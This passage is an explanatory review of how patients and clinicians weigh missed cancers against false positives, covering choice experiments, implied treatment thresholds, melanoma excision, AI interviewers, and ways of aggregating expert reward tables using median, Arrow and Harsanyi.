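In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options with different features, and a statistical model finds the weights that best explain their choices, so nobody has to state a weight. Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, gave 250 women in England and Wales 12 such choices, each between two hypothetical tests and no screening. The tests differed in four numbers per 10,000 women over ten years: deaths from ovarian cancer, false positives, missed cancers and overdiagnoses (cancers found and treated that would never have caused symptoms).

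The logit model gives each option a utility V, found by multiplying each of these numbers by its weight and adding the results. The probability of choosing A over B is then

e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)),

which is 50% when the utilities are equal and approaches 100% as A pulls ahead. Hall and colleagues used a version that lets the weights vary between people. The average weights were −0.14 for a death, −0.05 for a missed cancer, −0.06 for an overdiagnosis and −0.00068 for a false positive.

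Suppose test A leads to 10 fewer deaths than test B but 1,000 more false positives. Test A's utility is higher by 10 × 0.14 − 1,000 × 0.00068 = 0.72, so a woman with average weights would choose it about 67% of the time. If test A led to about 2,050 more false positives, she would be equally likely to choose either test.

Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate. On average, the women would accept 205 more false positives, or 2.59 more missed cancers, to avoid one death. Dividing 205 by 2.59 gives about 79 false positives for one extra cancer found, which corresponds to a threshold of 1/80, or 1.25%. Both figures assume the number of deaths stays the same. If one in five of the extra cancers found also meant a death avoided, the exchange rate would rise by 205/5 = 41, to about 120.

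The calculation treats every additional false positive as equally bad, and an average can hide large differences between people. *Women's benefits and harms trade-offs in breast cancer screening* (Sicsic, Pelletier-Fleury and Moumjid, 2018) reports a French experiment in which women would accept an average of 47.8 false positives to avoid one death, but the median was 27.2. A developer who used the average would greatly overestimate how many false positives the typical woman would accept.

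Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, used a simpler design to study scans for bowel cancer. Participants compared a standard scan with one whose sensitivity was 10 percentage points higher. The specificity of the more sensitive scan varied from question to question, and the researchers recorded the largest drop in specificity each participant would accept. The median was 45 percentage points.

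To turn this into an exchange rate, take 5,000 people, of whom 0.2%, or 10, have cancer. Raising sensitivity by 10 points finds one more cancer, and lowering specificity by 45 points produces about 2,250 more false positives among the other 4,990. The exchange rate is therefore about 2,250 false positives per additional cancer found, equivalent to a threshold of about 0.04%.

This rate depends heavily on how common the cancer is. If 2% of people had it, the same answer would mean ten more cancers found and about 2,200 more false positives, or 220 to 1. Boone and colleagues showed participants both percentages and counts. Anyone who looked mainly at the percentages would have given the same answer at either prevalence, so the tenfold difference in the rate would come from the arithmetic, not from their values.

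### Wording and numbers

The wording of a question, including whether it raises regret, can change the preference it is meant to measure. In the randomised experiment *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making* (2016), participants used a decision aid to choose between two breast cancer operations, lumpectomy, which removes the tumour, and mastectomy, which removes the breast. Of those given the standard aid, 77% chose lumpectomy, compared with 91% of those given a version that addressed regret.

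People may also respond very little to the size of a harm. In interviews for *Women's experiences of age-related discontinuation from mammography screening* (2023), all the women judged that the benefits of screening outweighed the harms, however large the harms were. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a choice experiment with 1,018 UK adults, about two-thirds of whom belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it brought only harms. Varying the number of overdiagnoses across the study's full range changed the predicted probability of choosing screening by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

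The exchange rate between false positives and missed cancers may also depend on the range of numbers people are shown. In the general-population sample of Dennison and colleagues, the weights were −0.022 for a missed cancer and −0.002 for a false positive, an exchange rate of around 11 false positives per missed cancer. The rate in Hall and colleagues' ovarian study, the other British experiment, was 79. Hall and colleagues showed women tests with up to 4,000 false positives and 20 missed cancers per 10,000, a ratio of 200 to 1. Dennison and colleagues showed people up to 500 false positives and 50 missed cancers per 1,000, a ratio of 10 to 1. If people mostly notice whether a number is high or low compared with the others they have seen, the exchange rate will follow the designer's choice of range. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies also differed in the type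 of cancer and the time period.

Overdiagnosis is especially hard to ask about, because many patients are unfamiliar with the idea. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* (2019) found that women would accept a significant risk of overdiagnosis in return for an earlier diagnosis. But it rated confidence in the findings on screening as only low to moderate, partly because participants did not understand the outcomes well enough. Hall and colleagues note that people in most studies are sceptical of overdiagnosis, or even hostile to the idea, since they see finding any cancer early as good. It is difficult to know how much of this is a value judgement and how much is misunderstanding.

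### Invented answers and imagined illness

Some people have no settled view before the interview and form one while answering. When one group in the study by Jacobs and colleagues repeated the points exercise after seeing its results, its threshold fell from 60.7% to 51.8%, while another group's fell only from 45.6% to 41.5%. The revised answers may be better considered, or participants may have moved towards the average they had just seen.

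Most respondents are also imagining an illness they have never had, and may not foresee how they would adapt to it. Boone and colleagues excluded people with a history of bowel cancer to avoid bias. This makes sense for a screening test, since most people who take one are healthy, but it means nobody in the sample knew from experience what a missed bowel cancer was like. Experiencing false alarms doesn't necessarily make people more critical of them. Four of the women in the mammography interviews had received false positives, and they remained enthusiastic about screening.

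Hypothetical choices can also differ from real ones. Dennison and colleagues used their respondents' choices to predict that 9% to 50% of people would attend breast screening, depending on the sample, but the actual figure in England was 70%. They predicted 78% to 87% for bowel screening, where actual attendance was 72%. Real decisions also depend on things the experiment left out, such as reassurance and trust in the health service, so neither the predicted nor the actual attendance is a pure measure of how people weigh outcomes.

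### Checks and remedies

The simplest check is a question in which one option is obviously better. In the ovarian study, 12 of 250 women chose a test that was worse than the alternative, and leaving them out did not significantly change the results. Boone and colleagues also repeated a question to see whether people gave the same answer. These checks catch inattention, but someone who always picks the option with the fewest deaths and ignores everything else can still pass.

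Dennison and colleagues began with three true-or-false comprehension questions but removed them because people found them intimidating and dropped out, so they could not tell how well participants had understood the choices. Excluding people who seem irrational can bias a sample. In the bowel cancer study, 25% of participants accepted any loss of specificity to find one more cancer, and they were older and less educated than the others. Their answers may reflect confusion or a firmly held value, and Boone and colleagues kept these participants in the analysis.

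However, they showed extra slides about the harms of false positives to people who had accepted the lowest specificity, and about a third changed their minds. This suggests that many of the first answers were not firm, but only people at one extreme saw the slides. A fairer test would also challenge people who gave up sensitivity very easily.

Researchers can also teach people before asking for their preferences. Participants in *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* (2022) received training on the denominators behind test results, along with quizzes and feedback. *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening* reports on a randomised trial with 879 Australian women, in which a decision aid that explained overdiagnosis increased the share making an informed choice.

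An interviewer can also translate the answers back into consequences. A patient whose answers imply a 5% threshold would accept having 19 harmless moles removed to find one melanoma. If that sounds wrong to the patient, at least one of the answers needs to change. Asking the same person in two formats also helps, because the interviewer can follow up on disagreements like the one between 5% and 18%.

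### A questionnaire for patients

Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, propose that patients fill in a "risk-value" questionnaire at screening or earlier. An AI system could then adjust its recommendation to the patient's profile, or a clinician could use the profile alongside the AI's probability. They based the idea on the questionnaire that financial advisers give to investors, which asks how far they agree, for example, that they prefer investments with little fluctuation and lower returns.

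The medical version would cover false positives and false negatives, overdiagnosis, overtreatment and undertreatment, and the value of extra years at different levels of quality of life. One suggested statement is that the patient would rather risk surgical complications from treating a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer.

The proposal would let patients override their profile, for example by saying that although they usually hate false alarms, this time they mainly want to avoid a missed cancer. The system would use a sensible default threshold for patients who have no preference or prefer not to give one. Birch and colleagues also call for explanations of unfamiliar ideas such as overdiagnosis, and for trials of the questions' wording, because framing could affect the answers.

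The questionnaire is a proposal and has no scoring formula. Agreement with a statement shows which way a patient leans, but setting a threshold requires a ratio, such as how many needless operations the patient would accept per cancer found. A patient who answers "strongly agree" might accept 10 or 200. The questionnaire also deliberately covers attitudes to risk as well as the value of outcomes, so a developer would have to decide how to separate or combine them. Including a few questions with explicit trade-offs would help.

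### Interviews by AI

Researchers have also tested language models as interviewers, which, unlike a fixed questionnaire, can ask follow-up questions and explain unfamiliar terms. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) describes a test in financial advice, the field that inspired Birch and colleagues. Participants played investors with preferences set by the researchers, and a model questioned them until it judged that it had covered every topic, including acceptable risk. The researchers then compared the model's profile of each investor with the preferences they had assigned. Medical interviews are harder to score because there is no correct profile of a real patient's values to compare against.

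*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (2026) tested a conversation of about five minutes with emergency department patients about what mattered in their care. It measured how many patients finished and how heard and understood they felt. These are useful measures of acceptability, but a patient can feel heard even if the system records the wrong priorities. The study also had no comparison group.

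The workshops in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) used a form of repeated questioning. Participants trained an AI agent that might later speak for them about resuscitation. They described their goals, rated trade-offs on two scales from 1 to 10, then made decisions about resuscitation in five scenarios and gave their reasons. After each round, the agent used the latest answers to recommend a choice in the next scenario, so participants could see what their answers led to and revise those answers.

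A longer interview does not guarantee better information about trade-offs. For *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), an AI interviewed 46 people for an hour each, and the researchers examined what the interviews revealed about the participants' decisions in 25 dilemmas involving values. They concluded that interviews elicit traits, not decision policies. Knowing that a patient is anxious or conscientious doesn't reveal how many needless excisions they would accept to find a melanoma, so an interviewer has to ask about that directly.

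Replacing the respondents with AI looks even less promising. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) had language models play different roles in planning an emergency department and choose between pairs of plans that differed in two outcomes. The researchers fitted a choice model, as they would for people, and checked it on new pairs. Once they had accounted for which plan came first, the outcomes helped predict the choice in only two of the six combinations of language model and role.

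## How patients and clinicians weigh missed disease against false alarms

Most people asked about this trade-off would accept many false alarms to avoid one missed cancer. Patients seem to accept more than health professionals do, but patients differ greatly from one another. The evidence comes mainly from studies of screening for breast, bowel and ovarian cancer, with much less on skin cancer.

### The same question for patients and professionals

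In their study of bowel scans, Boone and colleagues compared 72 patients aged 55 or over with 50 health professionals, including doctors, nurses and radiographers. Both groups traded specificity for a gain of 10 percentage points in sensitivity, once for cancer and once for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Each false positive meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, and participants learned that the procedure perforates the bowel in about 1 in 500 people.

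| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false positives accepted per extra cancer found (median) | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Middle half of answers | 2,750 to over 4,250 | 750 to 2,250 |
| Implied threshold | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Extra false positives accepted per extra polyp case found (median) | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Middle half of answers | 4.5 to 19.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Implied threshold | 5.7% | 18% |

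The published medians for polyps, 22 and 6, are higher than the table's, apparently because they are based on false positives among all 5,000 people scanned. The 1,250 people with polyps cannot be false positives, so the table uses only the other 3,750.

The patients' figure for cancer is rough because the median patient accepted the largest loss of specificity on offer, from 95% to 10%. After extra slides about the harms, 38% of patients and 6% of professionals would still accept any loss on offer. At the patients' median rate, finding one more cancer would mean eight or nine perforated bowels. Some patients may truly accept that many, but others probably didn't work out the number.

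The gap between the patients' and professionals' thresholds matters only at some probabilities of disease. Someone with a 1% chance of bowel cancer should have a colonoscopy under either threshold. After a negative result on the standard scan, though, the chance falls to about 0.03%, which is above the patients' threshold and below the professionals'. If the patients' answers were taken literally, everyone would have a colonoscopy whatever the scan showed, so the scan would be pointless. For polyps, the groups would disagree about anyone with a probability between about 6% and 18%.

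Boone and colleagues also asked what people would pay for the extra sensitivity if it brought no additional false positives. For cancer, the median patient chose £201–500 and the median professional £101–200, although the patients had about half the professionals' income. This suggests that patients value finding a cancer more, and don't simply mind false alarms less. For polyps, the two groups' prices did not differ significantly, but a third of the patients declined to name a price, so this is weak evidence about why the groups differ.

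Professional training is one possible reason. But the patients were also older and had left education earlier, and the study can't separate these influences.

### False-positive mammograms

*US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2000) reports a postal survey of 479 American women with no history of breast cancer. When asked how many false positives they would accept per life saved by mammography, 63% said 500 or more, and 37% said 10,000 or more. The researchers estimated that the real number was between 30 and 200.

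Boone and colleagues cite this survey as showing that women would accept 500 false positives to avoid one missed cancer, but the women were asked how many they would accept per life saved. The difference matters because finding a cancer earlier does not always save a life. If finding five more cancers saved one life, 500 false positives per life would be 100 per cancer, which implies a threshold of about 1%. At 10,000 per life, or 2,000 per cancer, the threshold would be about 0.05%.

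Schwartz and colleagues found little sign that women tolerated so many false positives because they overestimated what mammography achieves. None of the women thought that screening removed the risk of dying of breast cancer, and they underestimated how many cancers a mammogram finds. Having had a false alarm did not seem to change women's minds either. Among the 76 whose biopsy had found no cancer, 71% accepted 500 or more false positives per life saved, and 39% accepted 10,000 or more.

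False alarms can do lasting harm. The *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes two European studies in which women with false-positive mammograms still had worse psychosocial outcomes three years later than women with negative results. An American study in the same review found that the additional anxiety had gone within a year. A woman may suffer from a false alarm and still think the screening worthwhile, so a developer can't infer from women's acceptance of false positives that H, the harm of a false positive, is zero.

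The review also cites a choice experiment with 1,018 European women. Over 60% accepted a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is about 7 false positives per cancer detected, far fewer than in the American survey, but many of the women who accepted this rate might have accepted a higher one.

### Overdetection

In *People's willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening*, Van den Bruel, Jones and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 British adults how much overdetection, also called overdiagnosis, they would accept. Respondents stated how many people out of 1,000 screened could be treated for a harmless cancer before screening stopped being acceptable. In one scenario screening prevented one death per 1,000, and in the other it prevented five.

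| Screening for | Accepted if 1 death prevented (median) | Accepted if 5 deaths prevented (median) | Per death, if 5 prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (women) | 150 | 314 | 63 |
| Bowel cancer (women) | 120 | 231 | 46 |
| Prostate cancer (men) | 126 | 231 | 46 |
| Bowel cancer (men) | 112 | 199 | 40 |

Respondents accepted more overdetection when screening prevented more deaths, so they paid some attention to the benefits, but acceptance only about doubled when the benefit grew fivefold. A developer who used the first breast cancer scenario would conclude that women accept 150 overdetected cancers per death prevented, while one who used the second would conclude that they accept 63.

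The answer scale can make an even larger difference. Van den Bruel and colleagues let people enter any number up to 1,000, whereas an earlier online survey they cite offered seven answer categories, mostly low numbers, with a maximum of 100 per 1,000 people screened. The median in that earlier survey was one overdetected case per life saved.

The answers also varied widely between people. Depending on the scenario, 4% to 7% of respondents would accept no overdetection, and 7% to 14% would accept it in everyone screened. People aged 50 or over accepted less than younger people. In the scenario with the larger benefit, people with degrees accepted more than people without, so a lack of education alone does not explain high tolerance.

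More recent evidence also shows high acceptance. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a 2024 review for the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, describes a survey of 803 women in the Netherlands and Australia. Depending on the treatment involved, 50% to 57% would always take part in screening, even with six overdiagnosed cancers for each death avoided. Only 33% of participants could pick out the correct definition of overdiagnosis, so it is unclear how many understood what they were accepting.

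Overdetection lowers B, the average benefit of treating a diseased person, because some of the people treated gain nothing. A pathologist who examines an overdetected melanoma will still call it melanoma, so the excision counts as a true positive. These figures therefore can't be used in a reward table as the harm of a false positive.

### Larger differences within each group

Patients' median trade-off rate for bowel cancer was about 3.4 times the professionals'. Among the American women, by contrast, 37% accepted at least 10,000 false positives per life saved, and another 37% did not accept even 500. The first group of women therefore accepted at least 20 times as many false positives as the second.

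Schwartz and colleagues also came close to measuring treatment thresholds. They described ductal carcinoma in situ, a breast abnormality that sometimes becomes invasive cancer, and asked the women whether they would want treatment at different probabilities of invasion. At a 1% chance, 42% chose treatment, and at a 33% chance, 78% did. The women's thresholds therefore varied too much for any single threshold to serve them all well. About four in ten had a threshold of 1% or less, which implies that B is at least 99 times H, while about two in ten had a threshold above 33%, which implies that B is less than about twice H.

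Women in the ovarian cancer experiment by Hall and colleagues differed widely in their aversion to false positives, so the average is a poor guide to individual preferences. The standard deviation of the weight on false positives was 0.00065, almost as large as the average weight of 0.00068. If the weight on deaths stays at its average, a woman with average aversion to false positives would accept 205 of them per death avoided. That number falls to about 105 for a woman one standard deviation more averse and rises to about 5,000 for a woman one standard deviation less averse.

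Some of this variation is associated with attitudes that a clinic could ask about. Women were more likely to refuse both tests if they worried little about ovarian cancer, thought their own risk was low, or described themselves as unwilling to take risks. Cautious patients may not always want more testing, since tests also carry risks.

In the British choice experiment by Dennison and colleagues, two-thirds of respondents focused on deaths prevented and would probably choose screening even if it had no benefits. Roughly a quarter weighed the benefits against the harms. The remaining 8% to 10% had less clear priorities, though in the general-population sample they cared particularly about false positives. A threshold averaged across all respondents would mostly reflect the two-thirds whose choices depended least on the harms.

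Dennison and colleagues recruited two samples, one in which 22% of people had had cancer and one in which 5% had. The sample with more cancer survivors was more enthusiastic about screening, but each error, a false positive or a missed cancer, had the same weight in both samples after rounding. This suggests that having had cancer may affect people's enthusiasm for screening more than how they weigh the two errors, but the samples also differed in many other ways, including age and sex.

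Clinicians also disagree with one another, as they did over the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. In the polyp experiment, the middle half of professionals had thresholds from about 12% to 40%. Many pairs of professionals were further apart than the median patient (5.7%) and the median professional (18%). Using patients' average threshold instead of doctors' would therefore still give many people a threshold that doesn't suit them.

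### How many benign moles per melanoma?

There is little direct evidence on how many benign moles people would accept removing to find one melanoma. Barata and colleagues report thresholds from ten experts, but large surveys are hard to find.

Two Australian choice experiments come closest to asking patients how they weigh missed disease against false alarms. In *Direct to consumer mobile teledermoscopy for skin cancer screening*, 113 people chose between screening services that differed in seven features. Greater accuracy, fewer excisions and the involvement of a dermatologist all made a service significantly more attractive. In *Consumer preference and willingness to pay* (2021), Snoswell surveyed 199 people in a trial of teledermoscopy, in which patients photograph their own moles for a dermatologist to assess remotely, and concluded that people would pay for better accuracy and fewer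 excisions. So patients want to avoid excisions, but the amount they would pay does not show how many excisions they would accept per melanoma found.

Researchers evaluating skin cancer AI have had to choose a range of thresholds themselves. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* treats thresholds from 2% to 20% as relevant to a biopsy decision, which means B is between 4 and 49 times H. At a 5% threshold, showing dermatologists the AI's results was equivalent to avoiding about 15 to 20 unnecessary biopsies per 100 lesions without missing any melanomas. The analysis left out 22 keratinocyte carcinomas, a group of skin cancers that includes basal cell carcinoma, so it can't be used to weigh those cancers against melanoma or a benign mole.

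There is more evidence on what doctors do. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Deacon, Smith and Judson-Torres, 2021) gives a range from about 2 biopsies per melanoma found for some dermatologists to about 30 for primary care physicians. *Melanoma Detection in Pigmented Lesions ≤ 6 mm Selected for Excision* reports 51 melanomas among 692 excised lesions no wider than 4 mm, or 13.6 excisions per melanoma. *Factors influencing the number needed to excise*, an audit of 468 general practitioners in Perth between 1998 and 2000, found that excisions per melanoma reached 83 for the youngest patients.

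These numbers are averages over all the lesions a doctor removes, whereas a threshold is the melanoma probability of the least suspicious lesion the doctor would still remove. An average of 30 biopsies per melanoma therefore doesn't imply a threshold of about 3%. Suppose a doctor with a 5% threshold excises three lesions, with melanoma probabilities of 6%, 24% and 60%. The average is 30%, or about 3 excisions per melanoma, but the doctor would accept 20 excisions per melanoma for lesions at the threshold.

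The averages also depend on doctors' skill and on which patients they see. Deacon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put dermatologists' sensitivity for melanoma at 87.5% and their specificity at 81.4%, compared with 79.9% and 70.9% for primary care physicians. Dermatologists did better on both measures, so a different threshold alone would not explain the gap. At these rates, dermatologists would remove about 2 lesions per melanoma found if 20% of the lesions they assessed were melanomas, while primary care physicians would remove about 37 if only 1% were. Differences this large could therefore arise even if all the doctors weighed a missed melanoma against a needless excision in the same way.

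### What a German survey asked about AI

A 2024 survey led by the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg asked 178 patients and 115 dermatologists what they wanted from AI in skin cancer diagnosis. It used an adaptive conjoint design, a kind of choice experiment in which later questions depend on earlier answers. The imaginary AI systems differed in five features. Four were the same for everyone:

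- **Accuracy:** whether the AI performed worse than, as well as or better than the average dermatologist.
- **Explainability:** whether it showed the criteria and image regions behind each assessment.
- **Traceability:** whether the doctor, or both doctor and patient, could follow the assessment.
- **Integration:** whether the doctor saw the AI's assessment before or after making an independent decision, or only in cases of doubt.

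The fifth feature for patients was the information the AI used, such as images alone or images plus the patient's age. For dermatologists, it was the set of conditions the AI could tell apart.

In their choices, patients gave more weight to explainability (27%) than to accuracy (21%), while dermatologists gave more weight to accuracy (33%) than to explainability (20%). This difference in order is more informative than the differences in percentages, which are not strictly comparable between the groups because the fifth feature differed and each group's shares must add up to 100%.

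Many respondents also had firm requirements. An AI was unacceptable to 42% of patients and 48% of dermatologists if neither doctor nor patient could follow its assessment. More than a third of each group ruled out systems that did not explain individual cases. Views on these requirements varied much more within each group than between the two groups.

None of these answers can fill a reward table, because accuracy was a single feature that combined misses and false alarms. Suppose two systems each assess 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas. The first misses 10 melanomas and wrongly flags 90 harmless moles, while the second misses 90 and wrongly flags 10. Both are right 90% of the time, so a person who wants an AI that is "better than the average dermatologist" has given no reason to prefer either one, although a patient with a 5% threshold would strongly prefer the first.

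The weights also depend on the options the researchers chose. In a conjoint study, a feature's importance usually reflects the gap between its best and worst options, so a more alarming worst option for accuracy, such as an AI that misses half of all melanomas, would probably have raised accuracy's share. Explainability is a feature of the system, so it has no cell in a table of medical outcomes.

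The researchers also caution that many respondents had a history of melanoma and may see AI differently from the general population. This would be a concern for a system intended for the general public even if the survey had measured the trade-off directly.

Dermatologists in the survey wanted an AI that could distinguish several conditions, not just melanoma from ordinary moles. This supports using a table with several rows, but doesn't establish what numbers to put in them.

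### When the doctor and the AI disagree

For *Patient Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Malignant Melanoma Diagnosis*, Lykke Lorentzen, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten Danish patients at high risk of melanoma, seven of whom had already had it. When asked what should happen if the doctor and the AI disagreed about a lesion, the patients wanted it removed rather than siding with either one.

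This preference amounts to removing a lesion whenever either the doctor or the AI suspects melanoma. If each has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and they make their mistakes independently, this rule raises sensitivity to 99% and lowers specificity to 64%. Among 1,000 lesions with 50 melanomas, it finds 4.5 more melanomas than the doctor alone and removes 152 more harmless moles, or about 34 for each additional melanoma. A patient with a 5% threshold would accept only 19 and so should not want this rule. The ten patients didn't see numbers like these, so their answers may express a general fear of melanoma more than a considered trade-off.

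Dermatologists also tend to act on their own suspicion. *Patient and dermatologists' perspectives on augmented intelligence for melanoma screening* (Goessinger, Niederfeilner and colleagues, 2024) followed 205 patients and 8 dermatologists at a Swiss hospital. When their assessments differed from the AI's, dermatologists trusted its benign reading over their own suspicion of cancer in only 1.5% of cases, although most expressed high trust in its results. They may have feared a missed melanoma much more than a needless excision, or thought their own judgement more reliable.

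## Combining the judgements of several people

A system with one threshold or one reward table has to use a single set of numbers, even when the people consulted disagree. Aggregation means turning their answers into one threshold, table or ranking. Different aggregation methods can lead the system to make different recommendations for the same patient, even when everyone's answers stay the same.

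### Reaching agreement by discussion

The simplest procedure is to have a few experts meet and agree on one table. Three dermatologists wrote the main reward table of Barata and colleagues by consensus. For other comparisons, the researchers took the medians of ten experts' numbers, and in one case the minimum. Meeting to agree on a table is quick, but the result may mostly reflect the views of the most senior or most talkative expert.

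Structured methods are meant to prevent this. In the nominal group technique, which Yu and colleagues describe, participants write down their preferences independently, share them, discuss them and then vote. In a Delphi study, participants usually don't meet. They fill in a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, over several rounds.

Yu and colleagues think structured discussion can overcome groupthink, but they warn that voting has its own limits and that the group's result may not match individual members' preferences. It is also hard to tell why answers converge between rounds. As in the points exercise of Jacobs and colleagues, people may have learned something or just moved towards the average.

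### Averaging three experts' numbers

If the experts still disagree, someone has to combine their numbers with a formula. Suppose three invented experts each state the harm H of excising a harmless mole and the benefit B of excising a melanoma, on whatever scale they like:

| Expert | H | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Baker | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Cole | 5 | 100 | 5% |

Taking the median of each column can produce a recommendation that most of the experts disagree with. The median H is 5 and the median B is 10, so the threshold is 5/15, or 33%. If a lesion has a 20% chance of melanoma, the system will recommend waiting, but Ames and Cole, two of the three experts, would excise it.

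The problem is that the experts used different units. Baker's 10 and 10 mean the same as 1 and 1, since only the ratio affects decisions. If Baker had written 1 and 1, the medians would have been 1 and 9, and the group's threshold would have been 10% instead of 33%.

The solution is to put everyone's values on the same scale before combining them. If H is 1 for every expert, the values of B become 9, 1 and 20. Their median is 9, which gives a threshold of 10%, the same as the median of the three original thresholds. The table compares several methods.

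| Method | Threshold | At a 20% chance of melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Median of H and of B, as written | 33% | Wait |
| Mean of H and of B, as written | 12% | Excise |
| Median of the thresholds | 10% | Excise |
| Mean of the thresholds | 22% | Wait |
| Set H to 1 for everyone, then take the median of B | 10% | Excise |
| Set H to 1 for everyone, then take the mean of B | 9% | Excise |
| Set B to 1 for everyone, then take the median of H | 10% | Excise |
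| Set B to 1 for everyone, then take the mean of H | 28% | Wait |

With a common unit, the median gives 10% whether H or B is fixed. The mean gives 9% when H is fixed and 28% when B is fixed, because the largest number has the most influence on an average. The largest number is Cole's B when H is fixed and Baker's H when B is fixed.

The median loses this advantage in larger tables. Suppose all three experts set the harm of a needless excision at 1, and they value excising a melanoma at 10, 20 and 40 and excising a basal cell carcinoma at 5, 2 and 8, respectively. The medians are 20 and 5, so in the combined table, excising a melanoma is worth 4 times as much as excising a basal cell carcinoma, but the median of the experts' own ratios (2, 10 and 5) is 5. A developer who fixed the value of excising a melanoma, instead of the harm of a needless excision, would get a slightly different table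 from the same answers.

### Why a single threshold is easy

The median threshold has a strong claim to represent the group. At any probability of melanoma, it leads to excision when most of the experts would excise and to waiting when most would wait. (This assumes an odd number of experts. With an even number, they may split equally.)

The median threshold, 10%, would also win a majority vote against any other. The further a threshold is from an expert's own in either direction, the worse it is by that expert's values. Cole, for example, wants 5%. A threshold of 10% would leave some patients untreated whom Cole would treat, and 33% would leave those patients and others untreated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls such preferences single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the median person's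 favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. Here, Ames and Cole would vote for 10% over anything higher, and Ames and Baker would vote for it over anything lower.

The median also gives people little reason to exaggerate. If Baker claimed a threshold of 90% instead of 50%, the median would stay at 10%, but the mean would rise from 22% to 35%, closer to what Baker wants. The median stays put because it ignores how far the other experts are from the middle one, which is a disadvantage if Baker sincerely holds an extreme view and has good reasons for it.

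### Why several actions are harder

Adding a third action can leave the group with no clear favourite. Suppose the experts reconsider the lesion with a 20% chance of melanoma, but can now also monitor it. The table gives each action's value compared with dismissing the lesion, in units of one needless excision.

| Expert | Excise: melanoma / mole | Monitor: melanoma / mole | Expected gain from excising | Expected gain from monitoring | Ranking |
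|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 9 / −1 | 7 / −0.25 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Monitor, excise, dismiss |
| Baker | 1 / −1 | 0.75 / −0.25 | −0.6 | −0.05 | Dismiss, monitor, excise |
| Cole | 20 / −1 | 10 / −3 | 3.2 | −0.4 | Excise, dismiss, monitor |

Cole thinks that months of worry about a harmless mole are three times as bad as a small scar, and so ranks monitoring last. Each expert's ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ames and Baker prefer monitoring to excision, Ames and Cole prefer excision to dismissal, and Baker and Cole prefer dismissal to monitoring. Whichever action the group picks, two of the three experts would prefer a different one.

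The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. It could not occur here if nobody ranked monitoring last, because the experts' preferences would then be single-peaked along a line from dismissing to monitoring to excising. Discussion may help by getting people to arrange the options along the same line. The Encyclopedia describes experiments in which people's preferences before and after group deliberation were consistent with this idea, but says more research is needed.

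### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group, and asked for five things:

- The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, which may include ties but never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
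- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule satisfies all five conditions when two or more people take part. Majority voting fails only the second.

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which contain no information about how strongly people feel. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Reward tables do contain this information, but Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains if each person supplies utilities on their own scale. It disappears once the units are comparable between people, because the group can then add up everyone's gains and losses. The three experts' medians went wrong for a related reason, since their numbers had no common unit.

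### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives a reason for combining people's judgements by adding their utilities. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the theorem assumes that each person's evaluations and the group's evaluations follow expected utility theory. It also assumes that if one uncertain prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, the group must rank it at least as high, and higher if it is also better for someone. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

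An example with two patients and a coin toss shows the main idea of the proof. In one arrangement, both patients recover if the coin lands heads and neither does if it lands tails. In another, only the first patient recovers if it lands heads, and only the second if it lands tails. Each patient has a 50% chance of recovery either way, so the group must regard the arrangements as equally good. Whether the patients benefit together or separately therefore can't matter to the group, only the weighted total of their benefits. People who think that equality between patients matters in itself may reject this step.

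Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all the utilities in one person's table by ten doesn't change that person's own choices, but it gives them ten times the influence on the total. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen notes that the weights can't be separated from the individual utilities within expected utility theory, but shows that this is often possible outside it.

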